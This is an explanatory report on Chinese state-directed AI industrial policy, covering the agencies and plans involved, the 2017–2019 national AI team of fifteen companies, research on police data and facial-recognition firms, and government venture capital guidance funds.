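# State-directed AI industrial policy in China: targeted incentives, vertical integration and the control of firm creation

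## How the Chinese state steers the AI industry

China's AI industrial policy is the mix of plans, funds, purchases and rules that Chinese governments use to try to make the country's AI and robotics companies grow faster, or in different directions, than they would under market forces alone. Governments intervene throughout a company's life, giving start-ups money and cheap premises, buying their products, licensing their services and controlling their access to the stock exchange. Since 2017 the central government has treated AI as a national priority.

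The central government in Beijing sets national priorities, but provinces, cities and counties do much of the spending. Each has its own budget and officials, and often its own investment funds, and they compete with one another for companies. Most AI companies are private. How far the central government controls the outcome is therefore an open question, and the answer can vary from case to case.

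### The agencies

The Chinese Communist Party sets the general direction, and the State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into plans for every ministry and province. The current five-year plan shows the usual order of events. The Party's Central Committee adopted a proposal in October 2025, and the legislature's job was then to work out a detailed outline in March 2026, according to the introduction to CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translates Chinese policy documents.)

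The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency under the State Council, coordinates policy across ministries and checks provincial plans against the national one. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) writes plans for sectors including AI, chips and robots. The Ministry of Finance manages the central budget and puts central money into national investment funds. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) controls access to the mainland stock exchanges, where listing is one of the main ways for a start-up's investors to cash out. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) registers generative AI services, such as chatbots, before companies may open them to the public.

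These bodies compete for influence, and the lead on AI has shifted between them. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, trace it from the Ministry of Science and Technology, which coordinated the national AI plan of 2017, to the CAC during the crackdown on technology companies of 2020 to 2022. The NDRC became more influential after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 convinced Chinese leaders that they had fallen behind. Part of the evidence is that the NDRC is listed second among the signatories of the 2023 rules for generative AI, behind the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Signature order is weak evidence of who really decides, although it does affect budgets and careers in the Chinese bureaucracy. The State Council's August 2025 guidelines for "AI Plus", the programme to spread AI through the whole economy, also made the NDRC the coordinator (CSET, *Opinions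 of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation*, 2025).

Local governments and state-owned enterprises carry out most of China's AI industrial policy. A state-owned enterprise is a company that the central government or a local one owns or controls, such as the telecoms operators, the power companies and the large banks. These companies build infrastructure for the state and are also customers of AI companies. After the start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, Carnegie researchers saw state-owned enterprises and local governments hurry to install DeepSeek's models, even though they had billions of dollars of debt.

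### From a national plan to a city's subsidy

Lower governments use national plans to learn which projects will please their superiors. The plans seldom contain a budget or a list of companies. The State Council sent Made in China 2025, its manufacturing plan, to every province and ministry with a one-line order to implement it (CSET, *Made in China 2025*, 2022). In the AI Plus guidelines, it asked each region to adapt the work to local conditions.

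Provinces then publish their own versions with numerical targets, and cities and counties do the same. Liaoning, an old industrial province in the north-east, announced a plan for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027 that would combine Shenyang's heavy industry with Dalian's technology firms. But Liaoning announced this when AI Plus was still little more than a slogan. Carnegie researchers, writing before the guidelines appeared, called AI Plus "a policy meme". Some provinces also drew up AI plans before the 2017 national plan. A local plan that matches a national one is therefore weak evidence that the central government caused it.

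The 15th Five-Year Plan requires provinces to submit their development plans to the central planning authorities for alignment and to guide the plans of their cities and counties, according to EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation from a project on Chinese legal reform. These requirements apply to planning documents and do not ensure that, for example, a county's robot park fills with viable companies.

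Local officials have career reasons to support the AI industry. The Party appoints and rates local leaders from the level above and moves them to new posts every few years. Scholars call this a promotion tournament. *Climate promotion tournaments and collaborative governance* (2026), a study of climate policy, defines the term as higher governments motivating the officials below them by making career advancement conditional. A mayor who expects to leave within a few years needs results that superiors can see and count before then, such as a new factory, a new fund or a local robot company on the stock exchange, because a successor would get the credit for investments that pay off later.

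The rotation of officials also spreads industrial priorities from place to place. VoxChina's *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* found that new local leaders often shift support towards the sectors favoured in their previous post. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learn, in Order to Practise*, studied the same channel by matching the careers of city party secretaries with government work reports and export data for 1997 to 2013. Two cities may therefore back the same industry because the central government named it, because they are rivals, or because a party secretary moved from one to the other.

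Some political scientists doubt the tournament account, arguing that leaders promote followers whose loyalty they trust, often at the expense of competence, and that economic results count for less than connections. The disagreement matters less for AI than it might seem, because an official who wants to please a patron and one who wants to top a ranking both have reason to show progress on a priority the top leadership has announced. Influence from above has also strengthened. By the VoxChina economists' measure, cities have followed their provinces' choice of sectors more closely since about 2013.

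### The plans and their targets

Made in China 2025, which the State Council issued in May 2015, covers ten sectors, one of which combines machine tools with robots. An advisory body separately published a technical roadmap, known as the Green Book, with more than 250 targets. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, explains in *Made in China 2025* (2025) that the government calls the roadmap non-binding but most observers treat it as semi-official. By 2025 Chinese makers were to supply 70% of the robots sold in China and 70% of the key components. The components target reflected China's reliance on foreign suppliers. In testimony to the same commission, Cheung (2025) said that China depended on them for servo motors, reducers (the gearboxes in a robot's joints), sensors and control systems, and that the plan called for breakthroughs in all four.

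Robot makers grew very fast but fell short of these goals. Their interim target was half the home market by 2020, and the South China Morning Post's *China’s robotics revolution falls behind target* put their share at about 39%. The commission puts it at 52% for 2025, and the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, gives 57% of installations for 2024. The commission's figure is nearly three times the 2015 share, and the market tripled over the same period. Chinese suppliers reached a 30% share of components overall, but 80–90% in the middle price range.

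A second plan, for robots alone, set a goal of producing 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020, triple the earlier output. Casanova (2019), in *The Industrial Robotics Industry in China*, reports that the number of Chinese robotics firms grew by 1,686 in 2017, to over 6,500, a count that includes both parts makers and firms that assemble complete systems. Chinese firms still sold only about a quarter of the robots bought in China that year.

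In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, and related industries 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan at the same dates. Under the plan, companies should choose the technical route and take the lead on product standards, while government planned, guided and regulated. In December 2017 MIIT followed with a three-year action plan that contained nearer-term measures of progress, as DigiChina's *Translation* notes. None of this required new financing mechanisms, because government venture capital funds already existed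 in large numbers. The Carnegie researchers see the plan's effect as turning these funds towards AI.

While the 2017 targets concern the size of the AI industry, the AI Plus guidelines of August 2025 concern how widely everyone else uses its products. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It gave no formula for measuring this, which leaves local governments considerable room to report success. The NDRC and the National Energy Administration then issued a version for energy, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025). The manufacturing version, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, provides for the selection of 1,000 "benchmark enterprises"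 and sets a goal of putting three to five general-purpose AI models to deep use in factories.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, has three chapters on AI, covering computing power, algorithms and data; applications; and rules. It also lists embodied intelligence, the Chinese policy term for AI that senses and acts in the physical world, among the industries of the future, with humanoid robots as a product to bring to market. The trade body expects humanoid robots to be commercialised towards the end of the plan period. None of the plan's 20 headline indicators is specific to AI. The nearest is the share of core digital industries in national output, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5%. That indicator is "anticipatory", whereas those for carbon emissions and grain capacity are binding. The central government assigns responsibility for binding targets to particular bodies, but for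 industrial targets it undertakes only to create favourable conditions. A province that misses an AI target therefore breaks no rule, though its officials' careers and the money on offer give it reasons to try.

*China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, a 2026 Rhodium Group study with a preface by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, describes the sequence as a move from chosen sectors to "an industrial policy of everything". It says this breadth may dilute the policy's effect.

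### The levers

The Chinese state carries out its plans through policy instruments. DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) count 18 of them in *China’s Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, but five broad levers are enough to understand most cases.

State support comes as grants, tax breaks, cheap land, bank loans that regulators encourage, and investment by government guidance funds, which start with public money, draw in other investors and buy stakes in companies the state favours. The state also steers industries by withdrawing support. When local governments turned their attention to robots, subsidies for makers of computer-controlled machine tools began to decline, and the U.S.-China commission links the bankruptcies and mergers that followed to this shift. Large firms are rarely affected this way. The Rhodium analysts find that companies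 in the system seldom drop out of it, especially those owned by the central government.

Purchases by government offices, hospitals, schools and state-owned enterprises give a company revenue and a reference customer, which a grant cannot do. The 15th Five-Year Plan encourages governments to buy computing services, lease computing power and purchase more products of domestic innovation. Rhodium analysts regard this deliberate effort to create demand for new technologies as a major change from earlier policy, which concentrated on research. The risk is that state orders keep a company in business when it no longer has other customers.

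Controlling market access, by deciding who may operate and on what terms, costs the state almost nothing. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers AI services, the China Securities Regulatory Commission controls stock market listings, and the state limits foreign competitors. According to Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, those limits particularly helped Chinese providers of industrial cloud services and makers of electric vehicles. Control of market access most directly affects whether firms can be founded or enter a market, and how they leave it, whether through closure, merger, sale or a listing that lets investors sell their stakes. In 2020, for example, regulators halted the listing of Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba, at the last minute.

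An ownership stake gives the state information about a company and sometimes a vote. State bodies took board seats in several technology companies during the crackdown, and DiPippo and colleagues list minority stakes among the means of steering private firms, alongside regulation, Party organisations inside companies and the naming of champions. The size of a stake is a poor guide to the influence it gives, since a city fund with a few per cent and no board seat may be a passive investor, while a much smaller holding with a veto may let the state decide whether the company can be sold.

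The last lever is informal instruction, or window guidance, in which a regulator gives banks or companies unpublished directions with no legal text. A company that ignores them can expect trouble with its next permit. Carnegie research mentions directives telling leading AI scientists to avoid travel to the United States, as well as reports that provincial authorities told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek. Outsiders learn of such instructions through journalists and unnamed insiders, so some may go unreported.

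### One owner or a chain of partners

Vertical integration means that one firm, or a tightly linked group, controls successive stages of production. In AI, the stages are chips, data centres, models and applications. A company that controls several stages can design its chips for its own models and cover losses at one stage with profits from another. Its management settles disputes between divisions.

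Governments can try to build an integrated supply chain without a common owner. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, the central government calls for joint innovation across "model–chip–cloud–application" and for leading technology companies to head research consortia. A city might invest in a maker of robot joints, help a robot company move in next door, and ask a local carmaker to try out the robots. The result looks like an integrated supply chain, but the three companies still have separate shareholders, so the carmaker can lose interest or the joint maker can find a better customer. To hold the chain together, the city has to keep paying, buying or persuading at every link.

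Supply chains inside a single firm and those the state builds from separate companies often mix, and the term "vertically integrated" covers both in much of the literature. The U.S.-China commission names vertically integrated supply chains, along with long-term state support and economies of scale, among the factors behind China's successes under Made in China 2025, and says that policy helped companies to integrate. The distinction matters for control because the owner of an integrated firm can break its chain, while any member of a state-built chain can try to do so.

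### Four questions for every case

The cases begin in 2017, when the central government appointed technology companies to lead parts of AI research, and end in 2026, when it reversed the foreign sale of Manus, a maker of AI agents. The questions for each case are who started it, who paid, who chose the firms, and who could stop it. Different actors may fill these roles. For example, a province can pay for something the central government proposed, and investors can choose the companies that a ministry later praises.

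An episode began under central control if a central body ordered or proposed it before companies and local governments acted, and did so specifically enough to explain what they did next. A mention in a five-year plan does not meet this test if the industry was already booming when the plan was drafted.

Funding counts as centrally controlled if it comes from the central budget, a national fund or an enterprise owned by the central government. City funding is public too, but it does not count because the city bears the loss. Mandates are harder to classify. DiPippo and colleagues argue that, as local budgets tightened after about 2021, the state moved from direct spending towards instructions that spread the cost over companies and institutions. A firm that buys Chinese chips under state pressure pays for them itself, so who gave the instruction is a better guide to central control than who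 paid.

The central government chooses firms when a ministry or national fund picks companies by name or writes criteria that only a few can meet. A tax break open to every qualifying company does not select firms in this way. The 15th Five-Year Plan includes a promise to make industrial policy more general in this sense, but also one to nurture "unicorns", private start-ups worth over a billion dollars, and the manufacturing version of AI Plus includes 1,000 benchmark enterprises. If customers and private investors had already made a company a leader, an official title confirms their choice.

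The power to stop something is the easiest power to attribute to the centre and the easiest to exaggerate. On paper the central government can halt nearly anything in China, so the power alone does not distinguish one case from another. Better evidence is whether a central body told companies, investors or local governments to stop, whether they obeyed, and how much had already happened by then. If no central body tried to stop something, one can say at most that the centre tolerated it.

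## The technology companies appointed to China's national AI team

In November 2017, four months after the State Council published its national AI plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology assigned a field of AI to each of four technology companies. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, got self-driving cars. Alibaba's cloud division got smart cities, Tencent got medical imaging, and iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, got voice technology. The ministry wanted each of them to build an "open innovation platform", a collection of data, software and services that smaller companies could use to make their own products. The four became known as the national AI team.

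This was a central government initiative. The ministry announced the companies' names at the meeting that opened the implementation phase of the 2017 plan, and the central government set up an office to work on the plan with fifteen ministries and departments, according to *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a notice from the US technology trade group USITO. At the same meeting, the science minister, Wan Gang, stressed that companies should play the main role and that the approach should follow the market.

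### The fifteen companies

The ministry added SenseTime, a facial-recognition start-up, in 2018 and ten more companies on 29 August 2019, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *China Adds Huawei, Hikvision to National AI Innovation Platform* (Zhao, 2019) and *Huawei, Xiaomi and Other Chinese Firms to Give Public Access* (Jin, 2019) reported the ministry's list at the time. The insurer Ping An, one of the ten, put the total at fifteen in a statement on Business Wire. The fields of the 2019 group come from EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI*, which wrongly attributes the programme to the industry ministry, MIIT.

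| Company | Main business | Assigned field | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Search | Self-driving | 2017 |
| Alibaba | E-commerce, cloud computing | Smart cities | 2017 |
| Tencent | Messaging, games | Medical imaging | 2017 |
| iFlytek | Speech recognition | Voice | 2017 |
| SenseTime | Facial recognition | Smart vision | 2018 |
| Yitu | Facial recognition | Vision computing | 2019 |
| Megvii | Facial recognition | Image sensing | 2019 |
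| Hikvision | Surveillance cameras | Video sensing | 2019 |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment | Basic software and hardware | 2019 |
| Ping An | Insurance, banking | Inclusive finance | 2019 |
| JD.com | E-commerce | Supply chains | 2019 |
| MiningLamp | Data analysis | Marketing | 2019 |
| Qihoo 360 | Internet security | Cybersecurity | 2019 |
| TAL | Tutoring | Education | 2019 |
| Xiaomi | Phones, appliances | Smart homes | 2019 |

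The ministry's rules, translated in CSET's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* (2019), call in principle for one platform per field, with clear differences between platforms. Yet four of the fifteen platforms work in computer vision, and their fields (smart vision, vision computing, image sensing and video sensing) are hard to tell apart. The most likely explanation is that the ministry wanted all four companies and gave each one a separate label.

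### What the companies received and owed

The title brought little money. The guidance makes the companies the main source of funding and requires applicants to commit cash, staff and infrastructure for the long term. The central government also funded AI research through a parallel programme, but on a modest scale. The Ministry of Science and Technology's 2020 call for proposals, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, offered 560 million yuan (about $80 million) for 22 research tasks. Projects on applications had to contribute at least two yuan of their own for each yuan of central money. By comparison, Alibaba announced in October 2017 that it would spend $15 billion over three years on advanced technologies, including AI.

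Appointment to the team gave companies valuable access to public resources. DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) describes what the first five received: space for Baidu to test its vehicles, and access to city infrastructure for Alibaba, public medical data for Tencent, the judicial system for iFlytek and surveillance systems for SenseTime. Local bodies controlled much of this access. Tencent's diagnostic service, Miying, screened patients at a Shenzhen hospital for retinal damage caused by diabetes. iFlytek worked with the Shanghai courts on handling criminal cases, and with schools in ten provinces on marking spoken exams. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) also includes government bodies among iFlytek's partners in medicine and law, whereas a platform that Baidu and Huawei built for mobile app developers involved only companies.

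The ministry's endorsement made such a partnership politically safe for a mayor or a hospital director. Raymond Wang of the consultancy Roland Berger expected it to help Baidu deal with carmakers and Tencent get hospital data, according to *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. It is unknown how many of these partnerships the companies would have secured without the designation.

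In return, each company had to publish standard test datasets for its field, offer models and algorithms through open interfaces, and help small companies develop and test products on its platform. It also had to send an annual report to the provincial science department, which passed it on to the ministry. The guidance sets no minimum amount of data or software, no deadline and no fine. The only sanction is closure, which the text allows if the company can no longer carry out its duties or if the platform has a negative effect on society. The translators' introduction overstates this as a right to shut any platform at any time for any reason, although the second ground is broad.

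The duty to share was less of a burden because the companies had commercial reasons to do it anyway. A developer who learns to build with Baidu's tools may later pay for Baidu's cloud services. Baidu had already released PaddlePaddle, its free software for building AI models, in 2016, a year before its appointment. Sharing also gave the companies influence, since small firms that build on a platform have to accept its data formats and technical standards.

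### Picking winners or confirming leaders

The ministry selected the companies centrally, by name, but it chose from those that customers and investors had already put in the lead. Alibaba had begun its "City Brain" traffic project in Hangzhou in 2016, and Baidu had opened its self-driving software to other companies in April 2017. iFlytek already dominated voice recognition. From 2019 the rules made leadership a formal requirement. Huanqiu's *360安全大脑入选国家新一代人工智能开放创新平台*, a Chinese news report on Qihoo 360's appointment, describes the ministry as choosing large, representative companies in each field. DigiChina's analysts thought the platforms would probably have arisen without central planning.

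The selection procedure also favoured companies the ministry already knew. The ministry published the rules on 1 August 2019 and announced the ten winners four weeks later, which left little time for applications, provincial recommendations and expert review. The experts could include the people in charge of existing platforms, so a Baidu or Tencent manager might assess a new applicant.

Appointing a company that already leads its market can still change that market if the title helps the company pull further ahead. Wang warned in 2017 that the title could make things harder for latecomers. China had 3,341 AI companies at the end of 2018, according to China Services Info's *AI development plan draws map for innovation*, so fewer than one in 200 received the title. But the title conferred no monopoly, and DigiChina observed that many of the appointed companies competed in one another's fields.

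Measuring the effect of the title would require comparing the fifteen companies that held it with close rivals that missed out, and there are too few of either. Economists have measured one benefit of working for the state, access to government data, but far more companies had that access than held the title.

### What police data did for facial-recognition companies

Facial-recognition software improves with the number of faces in its training data, and the Chinese police have more footage of faces than any private company. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether companies that processed this footage for the police went on to develop more products for private customers. Police work could help a company do this, because it could reuse the data, or the algorithms it had trained on them, in a system for shops, but it could also tie up the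 company's engineers and lead it to neglect other customers.

The economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies, among them Yitu, Hikvision and a unit of Baidu, and matched them against almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of the companies, 1,095 had won at least one contract. The economists measured output by counting the software products each company had registered with MIIT, and trained a neural network to sort the products by intended customer.

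They could not see how much data each contract provided, so they used the local camera network as a proxy. A police contract counted as data-rich if the prefecture (the level of government below the province) had bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median when it awarded the contract, and data-poor otherwise. In a 2018 contract, police in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

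Comparing companies that had police contracts with companies that had none would have been misleading, because a contract also brings money, reputation and connections. The economists therefore compared companies whose first police contract was data-rich with companies whose first was data-poor, before and after the contract. In words, their model is:

*commercial products to date = the company's own fixed level + the effect of the calendar period + the effect of time since the first contract + an extra effect of time since the first contract if it was data-rich + error*

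The extra effect was about 1.0 commercial products after one year and 1.9 after three years, a rise of 20.2% on the level before the contract. Software for government customers also rose, by 2.9 products or 51.9%, so police work did not crowd out commercial work.

The data-poor group also grew, by about 5.8 commercial products in three years, so the 1.9 attributed to the data is only part of the growth that followed police contracts. This extra effect built up unevenly, and at eighteen months it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

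In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), David Yang, one of the three economists, illustrated the reuse with a shop that needs the same facial recognition to tell new visitors from returning ones. The companies also produced more software for storing and managing data after data-rich contracts. This suggests that they learned to handle large datasets, but accounting for it barely changed the main result.

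### The objection from selection

The companies with data-rich contracts were older than those in the other group, had raised more capital ($35.3 million against $19.9 million on average) and had already produced more software. The economist Matilde Bombardini raised a harder version of this problem when she discussed the study at a conference. In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, Bombardini (2021) suggested that prefectures with many cameras may be better at spotting companies that will grow. The extra products would then reflect good judgement by the police, and the data might have contributed nothing.

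Beraja and colleagues address selection in several ways. Their model removes fixed differences between companies, and the two groups showed no difference in software output or its trend before the contract. The estimate hardly changed when they let growth vary with a company's age, capital, funding rounds and earlier output. The effect was similar for companies above and below the median on an index of these characteristics. It also held when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out companies working for a government in their home province, where political connections should matter most.

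Bombardini also doubted the economists' measure of data, the number of cameras per resident. If Harbin had 100,000 cameras for 10.6 million people and Daqing 50,000 for 2.9 million, Daqing would count as richer in data, though its police would probably film fewer people. The economists reason that a dense network films the same face many times, which makes better training data. Their results held when they used the total number of cameras instead.

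These answers address everything visible in a company's past, but they cannot rule out that officials saw promise that had not yet shown up in capital or products. The economists acknowledge that they cannot directly control for such selection. For it to explain the growth, however, officials would have had to spot this promise more often in prefectures with many cameras, in companies both strong and weak on paper, and the growth would have had to start just when the contract did. An effect of the data seems more likely, though its exact size is less certain.

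Companies seem to have known the data were valuable, since more of them bid for data-rich contracts, and they bid lower. This is the study's best evidence of an incentive, although the same bidding also makes the selection problem worse. The police were buying surveillance, and Beraja and colleagues leave open whether the state intended to help the industry. Bombardini estimated that the data were worth as much to a company as a 10% subsidy, based on an earlier version of the study in which the effect was about half as large. She noted the harm to personal freedom and privacy, and asked why the government gave the benefit to so few companies if it was so great.

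The economists noted that preferential access may also keep new companies out. Their follow-up, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), looked at contracts that police awarded after local unrest. Companies that won one produced 48.6% more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting. Companies without contracts did not suffer and, if anything, gained. However, this last result covers only the software output of existing companies, so it cannot show whether anyone decided against founding one.

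### The appointed companies in 2026

National team status still had some value in August 2022, when the Ministry of Science and Technology launched ten demonstration uses of AI and wanted the platform companies to take part, according to Xinhua's *科技部首批支持建设十个人工智能示范应用场景* (2022). The list included self-driving, medical diagnosis, education, smart homes and supply chains, which all corresponded to fields the ministry had assigned earlier.

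Since then other bodies have taken over much of the work of opening AI tools to smaller firms. China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile launched AI Huanxin, a national open innovation platform, under the guidance of ministries and the commission that supervises centrally owned companies. MIIT now relies on open-source communities, where developers share models and code. Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *强基础、拓应用，人工智能如何打开发展新空间*, reported from a ministry briefing that August that the national community had more than 11 million users. Their summary of the officials' plans for the next five years covered open-source projects, investment funds and standards, but did not mention the fifteen platforms.

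Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei remain central to Chinese AI and develop their own large language models. The vision start-ups have struggled more. In October 2019, weeks after the third list, the US government restricted exports to SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, Hikvision and iFlytek over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Yitu and Megvii later withdrew their applications to go public in Shanghai.

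The Chinese state harmed TAL more directly than any other company on the team. The science ministry made TAL the national platform for education, but less than two years later, in July 2021, the central government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which was TAL's main business. The ministry's endorsement did not protect the company when the top leadership changed its mind about the industry.

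Several leading developers of language models are not among the fifteen, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Most were founded too late, DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2023 and MiniMax in 2021, but ByteDance was already a large company built on machine learning in 2017. The ministry had also divided AI by use (roads, hospitals, homes), and a general-purpose language model belongs to none of these fields. Appointment also did not provide the main things needed to train such a model, which are large amounts of computing power and text, much of it from the public internet. Footage from police cameras is of little help.

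New companies did not need the national-team title to enter the market. Chinese entrepreneurs registered 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to official figures in Lin (2026), *上半年生成式人工智能领域新设企业增长28.0%*. Most are presumably small businesses that use other companies' models, and few will train their own.

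## Government funds that invest in AI start-ups

The companies on the national AI team had to pay for their own platforms. The Chinese state supports younger companies differently, through government guidance funds that buy shares in them. A fund can sell its shares in a company that does well and reinvest the proceeds, but if the company fails, the fund loses its money like any other shareholder.

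The central government and some local governments started the first of these funds in the early 2000s. Local governments then set up an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018, according to *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Officials liked the funds partly because the central government restricted this kind of spending less than others, and partly because they were competing with officials elsewhere. A weaker economy and stricter rules have since cut the rate to about 115 a year. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, counted 1,741 funds in early 2020.

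Estimates of the funds' total size differ by trillions of yuan because some measure targets, others commitments or money under management. The funds' combined target was 12.19 trillion yuan at the end of 2023, but they managed only about 4.5 trillion in mid-2024 (杨, 2025, *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图*, China Securities Journal). Investors had committed 7.7 trillion yuan by the end of 2024, according to data from Zero2IPO cited by Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. They pay this money only when the fund's manager asks for it, so a city that announces a fund of 10 billion yuan may have spent only a fraction of that amount.

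### From the central budget to a start-up

The NDRC and the Ministry of Finance launched the national venture capital guidance fund on 26 December 2025. It starts with 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) of central government money, which the ministry raised by selling ultra-long bonds, according to The Edge Singapore. A national fund company invests this money in three regional funds, covering the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Shenzhen. China Daily (2025) reported that local governments, state-owned enterprises, financial institutions and private investors can add money at the regional level and below it.

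The regional funds invest in sub-funds and can also buy shares in companies directly. In mid-2026, CICC Capital, part of a state-controlled investment bank, reached preliminary agreements with nine sub-fund managers on behalf of the Beijing-area fund. The nine include the private firm Northern Light Venture Capital and several Tianjin investment companies, according to *一周产业基金*, a weekly round-up of new funds (Yao, 2026).

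The sub-fund's manager then finds start-ups and buys their shares. At least 70% of the national fund's capital must go to seed- or early-stage companies, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). The fund has ten years to invest and another ten to sell its stakes. *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025) reports 49 sub-funds and 27 investment projects in its initial batch.

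Officials decide which fields the funds invest in and on what terms, and professional managers are supposed to choose the companies. Most funds in the chain are limited partnerships, in which the limited partners supply money and the general partner runs the fund. According to Beraja and colleagues, a government agency is usually the general partner of a guidance fund and can veto investments. Further down the chain, the government is typically a limited partner, which formally leaves the choice of start-ups to the manager. But Wang writes that public investors often want to approve a manager's decisions, and that some veto companies or pick them.

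The National AI Industry Investment Fund (National AI fund) is smaller than the venture capital fund and has a single manager, Guozhi Investment, a state-backed firm in Shanghai. MIIT and the Ministry of Finance set it up in January 2025, days after the US government tightened its export controls on chips. It has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), which is three-fifths of the central government's contribution to the venture capital fund but more than a hundred times what the science ministry offered for AI research in its 2020 call for proposals. Part of the money came from the third phase of the Big Fund, the central fund for the chip industry. The National AI fund is meant for young companies along the whole AI supply chain, from computing power and data to robots and self-driving cars, and it has also taken a stake in DeepSeek. Judged by who provided the money and who chose the investments,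 it is more centrally controlled than the venture capital fund.

### How much outside money each public yuan must attract

Officials want the 100 billion yuan of central money in the venture capital fund to grow into a trillion. If public money makes up a share *s* of a fund, each public yuan has to bring in:

*outside yuan = 1 ÷ s − 1*

If the central government contributes 10%, other sources must supply nine yuan for each yuan it puts in. The two lower levels must raise very different amounts. Yao puts each regional fund at over 50 billion yuan, or at least 150 billion for the three, although Wang gives lower figures of 30 to 47 billion for their registered capital. The calculations below use Yao's figures and assume that all the money passes through sub-funds.

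| Level | Money at this level | Outside yuan for each yuan from the level above | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| National fund company | 100 billion yuan | – | NDRC and Ministry of Finance set fields and terms |
| Three regional funds | At least 150 billion | 0.5 | Regional managers choose sub-funds |
| More than 600 planned sub-funds | 1 trillion (goal) | About 5.7 | Sub-fund managers choose start-ups |

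The regional funds would supply only about 15% of the money in the sub-funds, so the sub-funds' managers would have to raise the rest. Panyu, a district of Guangzhou, requires a smaller share of outside money, allowing public money to make up at most 20% of a sub-fund. The district's 2024 guide for applicants, *番禺区战略性新兴产业创业投资引导基金2024年度申报指南*, also bars the public fund from being the largest investor and requires it to pay in only after the other investors, in proportion to what they have already paid. If the regional funds supplied 20% of every sub-fund, their 150 billion yuan would support sub-funds totalling 750 billion, a quarter short of the goal.

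The central government's stake shrinks with each layer of investment. If it supplies 10% of a sub-fund's money and the sub-fund buys 10% of a robot start-up, the central government indirectly owns 1% of the start-up. A stake that small gives it little say as an owner, so its influence has to come from the conditions it attaches to the money.

"Outside" money can also come from the state. Chinese policy documents call it "social capital", a term that includes investment by state-owned enterprises and state banks, according to a translators' note in the State Council General Office's *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council on Promoting* (2025). State investors supplied about 82% of new venture capital commitments in 2024. If the trillion yuan came from the same mix of investors, private investors would provide about 180 billion, less than two yuan for each yuan from the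 central government. Much of the rest would come from other government budgets or state-owned companies.

### Why private and foreign investors withdrew

Foreign venture capital paid for much of China's first generation of internet companies. Wang names IDG and Goldman Sachs among the early backers of companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Deals that included foreign investors made up 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture capital in 2018, but only roughly 20% by 2023.

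Tension between the United States and China drove much of this decline. In August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies. The order did not take effect until January 2025, but in anticipation many international firms separated from their Chinese branches, shrank them or left China. The share of Chinese venture fundraising that went to funds raising money in dollars fell from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025.

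Chinese private investors could not fill the gap, largely because of the Chinese government's decisions. New rules for asset managers in 2018 restricted the investment products through which wealthy savers had supplied most of the domestic private money. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and began investigating the ride-hailing company DiDi around the time of its New York listing, which DiDi later had to give up. DiDi's experience and a US law under which Chinese companies could be delisted over their audits made American listings a much less reliable way for investors to sell their stakes.

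Venture fundraising fell in 2024 to its lowest level in almost a decade. At a State Council briefing that June, according to a summary posted by the Zhengzhou city government (郑州市政府), NDRC officials said the industry lacked long-term money and that they wanted insurers and state funds to supply more of it. They also reported that venture firms with money complained they could not find good projects. More public money would not solve that second problem, because it does not increase the number of good companies and can raise the price of the few that exist.

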